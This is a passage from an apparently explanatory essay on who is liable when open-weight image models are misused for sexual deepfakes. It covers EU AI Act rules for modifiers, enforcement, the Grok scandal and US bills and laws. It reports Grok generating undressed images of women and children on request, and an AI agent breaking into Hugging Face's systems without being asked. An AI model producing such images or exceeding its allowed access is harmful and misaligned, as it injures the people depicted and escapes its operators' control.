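Since August 2026, companies that provide image-generating systems have had to mark the images in a way that computers can detect, and the exemption for open-source systems does not cover this duty. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Someone who runs a model at home can often remove the code that adds the mark. The act also requires businesses to disclose that a deepfake is artificial, but Soares points out that it exempts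 people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which probably includes the customer. A label would do little to help the neighbour, because a picture can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

### When a modifier takes on duties

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Often only the original developer knows that figure. In that case, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the modifier should use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^22 operations for an ordinary model and 3.3 × 10^24 for one with systemic risk.

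The stranger's fine-tuning would fall far below both figures. Someone who modified an ordinary model enough to cross the threshold would only have to document the changes and the new training data.

The Commission deliberately set the computing-power threshold high so that companies and researchers can adapt models without taking on a developer's paperwork. That is sensible for a hospital that adapts a language model to medical notes. But computing power is a poor test of danger here, because removing a safeguard takes far less of it than teaching a model a new skill. Someone can therefore release a modified version that is popular and harmful without having any duties under the rules for general-purpose models, while the original developer answers only for the version it published. Anyone who turns the modified model into an app has to comply with the act's separate rules for AI systems.

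The Commission will base its enforcement of the act on the guidelines, but they do not bind the courts. Only the European Union's highest court can authoritatively interpret the act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. In July 2026 the Union amended the act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, summarised in Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The amendment postponed most requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to December 2027 or later, but according to WSGR Data Advisor it did not delay enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models.

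The AI Office can now demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, though a recall would not stop downloaded copies from working.

The amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of an AI system built on a general-purpose model if the same provider developed both, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office would therefore supervise the example company's hosted service. The undressing app comes from a different provider, so national authorities would generally supervise it, and they may be unfamiliar with the model it uses.

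On 24 August the AI Office made its first formal demands for information from companies that develop general-purpose models. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, did not name the companies when she spoke to Euractiv for *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before the requests as very cooperative.

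The Commission has since concentrated on hacks and other incidents involving the models of large American companies. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed in response. The Future Society and other groups urged European leaders to follow up such requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market. No model developer appears to have been fined under the act by early December.

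The AI Office is unlikely to prioritize a publisher of image models. Soares reports that the office has 145 staff, of whom 34 work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told her that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Developers of models released before August 2025, including every version of Stable Diffusion discussed so far, have until August 2027 to comply.

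### Grok and the blaming of users

The Grok scandal tested the same defence before regulators in a case where the developer had every means of control. xAI runs Grok on its own servers and offers it in a separate app and on X, a social network in the same group. In late December 2025, X users began posting instructions under photographs of women and children, and Grok replied publicly with pictures of them undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of images showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more, an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

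Elon Musk wrote in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety team repeated the warning and said the company removed such material and suspended the accounts responsible. On 14 January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. He wrote that Grok generated images only when users asked and would refuse to make anything illegal. If someone got around this with a cunning prompt, he said, the company would fix the fault.

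Musk was right that users had asked for the pictures, and many had evidently meant to degrade the women in them. But he also said that Grok refuses illegal requests and that the company fixes it when it fails to, which amounts to saying that the company controls the result. X then limited image requests on the network to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that it had blocked edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Neither step would have made any difference if users alone decided what Grok produced.

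The company had also invested little in prevention. Vergnolle cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the service was growing to an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Supporters of open models can fairly use this case against their critics. The signatories of the July 2026 open letter argued that closed models are not inherently safe, and hosting Grok did not protect the people whose pictures it altered.

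### What the authorities did

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. The Online Safety Act requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked.

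Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the state of the case on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that some accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X, in circumstances largely unrelated to Grok, and X corrected this at once. Ofcom then dropped the part of the case about protecting children from pornography, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued a provisional decision.

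The European Commission opened its own case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is part of X's service, or at least a related system. The investigation was still open on 3 December.

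The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 over matters other than Grok, including the platform's blue checkmarks, which regulators considered deceptive. X is challenging the fine in court, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support the company's case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). A decision on Grok would probably meet the same opposition.

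California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of xAI on 14 January. Two days later he sent the company a letter demanding that it stop creating and distributing sexual images of children and of people who had not consented. Such a letter states the attorney general's view of the law, and he has to persuade a court if the company disagrees.

### Which of these powers would reach published weights?

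The British investigation depended on X being a service where people share content. The Online Safety Act covers search services, services that publish pornography and services where users encounter one another's content. Ofcom (2026) said on 3 February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok app, because a private exchange between one person and a chatbot usually falls outside these categories. It could consider only whether the app needed age checks for pornography. If the act did not cover the creation of illegal images by an app that xAI ran on its own servers, it would be very unlikely to cover their creation by a model downloaded to a customer's computer.

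The act can reach distribution platforms where users share models and images. Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom in July 2025, saying it could not afford to comply. Supporters of open models see this as a warning about what such duties do to small sites. The concern is serious, because British artists and researchers lost access too. The block also removed one easy source of models that generate images of real people, though only for those who did not get around it.

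The Digital Services Act's duty to assess systemic risks also applies to large services rather than to model files. Vergnolle's argument works because X had built Grok into its network. A developer that only publishes weights has no such network. If another company's platform adopts the model, the duty falls on that company. The remedies also depend on hosting the model. X could quickly restrict Grok to subscribers or block certain edits, while a publisher ordered to do the same could at most change the next version.

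Data protection law is the main exception. On 3 February, Britain's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation of X and xAI that covers Grok's development as well as its use. The office is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully and built in appropriate safeguards. Training on photographs of identifiable people involves personal data whether or not the developer publishes the weights, so an authority could ask the company in the example the same questions about how it trained its model. The authority would have more trouble holding the company responsible for the neighbour's photograph, which only the customer and the app-maker handled.

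### American proposals on liability for misuse

In 2024, California came close to making developers responsible for other people's modifications of their models. SB 1047, which Jeremy Howard opposed, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm and let the attorney general sue those who didn't. Under the bill's final version, the original developer would have remained responsible for a fine-tuned model unless the modifier had spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning it. Developers would therefore have been responsible for nearly all modified versions of their models, the reverse of the European rule.

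Open-source advocates objected most strongly to this part, arguing that a developer cannot foresee everything others will do with its weights. The bill's supporters replied that it required only reasonable care, and that a model anyone could cheaply make dangerous was already dangerous when released. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. It has no rule on liability for fine-tuned versions, and it does not cover intimate deepfakes because it focuses on catastrophic harm.

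Congress returned to the subject after a series of incidents with autonomous AI agents. In July 2026, an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 30 September, senators from both parties pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360 described this as an attempt to hold AI companies liable for such hacks. Holding makers liable contradicts the claim that only the user is responsible. But nobody had asked the agent to attack Hugging Face, so the senators' example is closer to Getty's watermarks than to the fake of the neighbour.

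Soares reports that American lawmakers have also proposed requiring developers to be able to shut down a model in an emergency. Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers, so a strict version of the rule would ban open weights at the capability levels it covered. Open-source advocates raised this objection to an early draft of SB 1047. California's legislators responded by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. This made the rule possible to obey, but it also meant that publishing a model reduced a developer's duties.

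Other federal proposals differ on how liable developers should be. The AI LEAD Act would allow product liability claims against them, while the RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield them from many lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems. In return, developers would have to publish details of how their models work, and they would lose the protection if they were reckless. The bill's rationale is that trained professionals can judge a tool's limits, so it would not protect a company whose model is used in an undressing app.

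Some states have barred a narrower excuse, that the AI itself was to blame. Under a 2024 Utah law, a business accused of breaking certain consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. Under California's broader AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants in civil cases who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that it caused the alleged harm autonomously.

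The laws bar defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, but developers of image models rarely argue this. They usually say that a person misused the model, and AB 316 expressly lets defendants argue about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. If the neighbour sued in California, the company could still blame the customer, the app-maker and the stranger, but it could not argue that the model had produced the image autonomously. The stranger could not argue this either, because the law covers those who modify a system as well as those who develop it.

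Another Californian law that took effect that month, AB 621, may be more useful to her. It makes people liable for knowingly facilitating or recklessly assisting the creation or publication of sexual deepfakes. The law presumes a violation if a company provides a service that keeps a deepfake pornography business running and doesn't stop within 30 days of receiving evidence of this. If the undressing app sent its customers' photographs to the company's paid API, the company would have 30 days from receiving that evidence to cut the app off. If the app ran on the free download instead, the company would have no service to withdraw.
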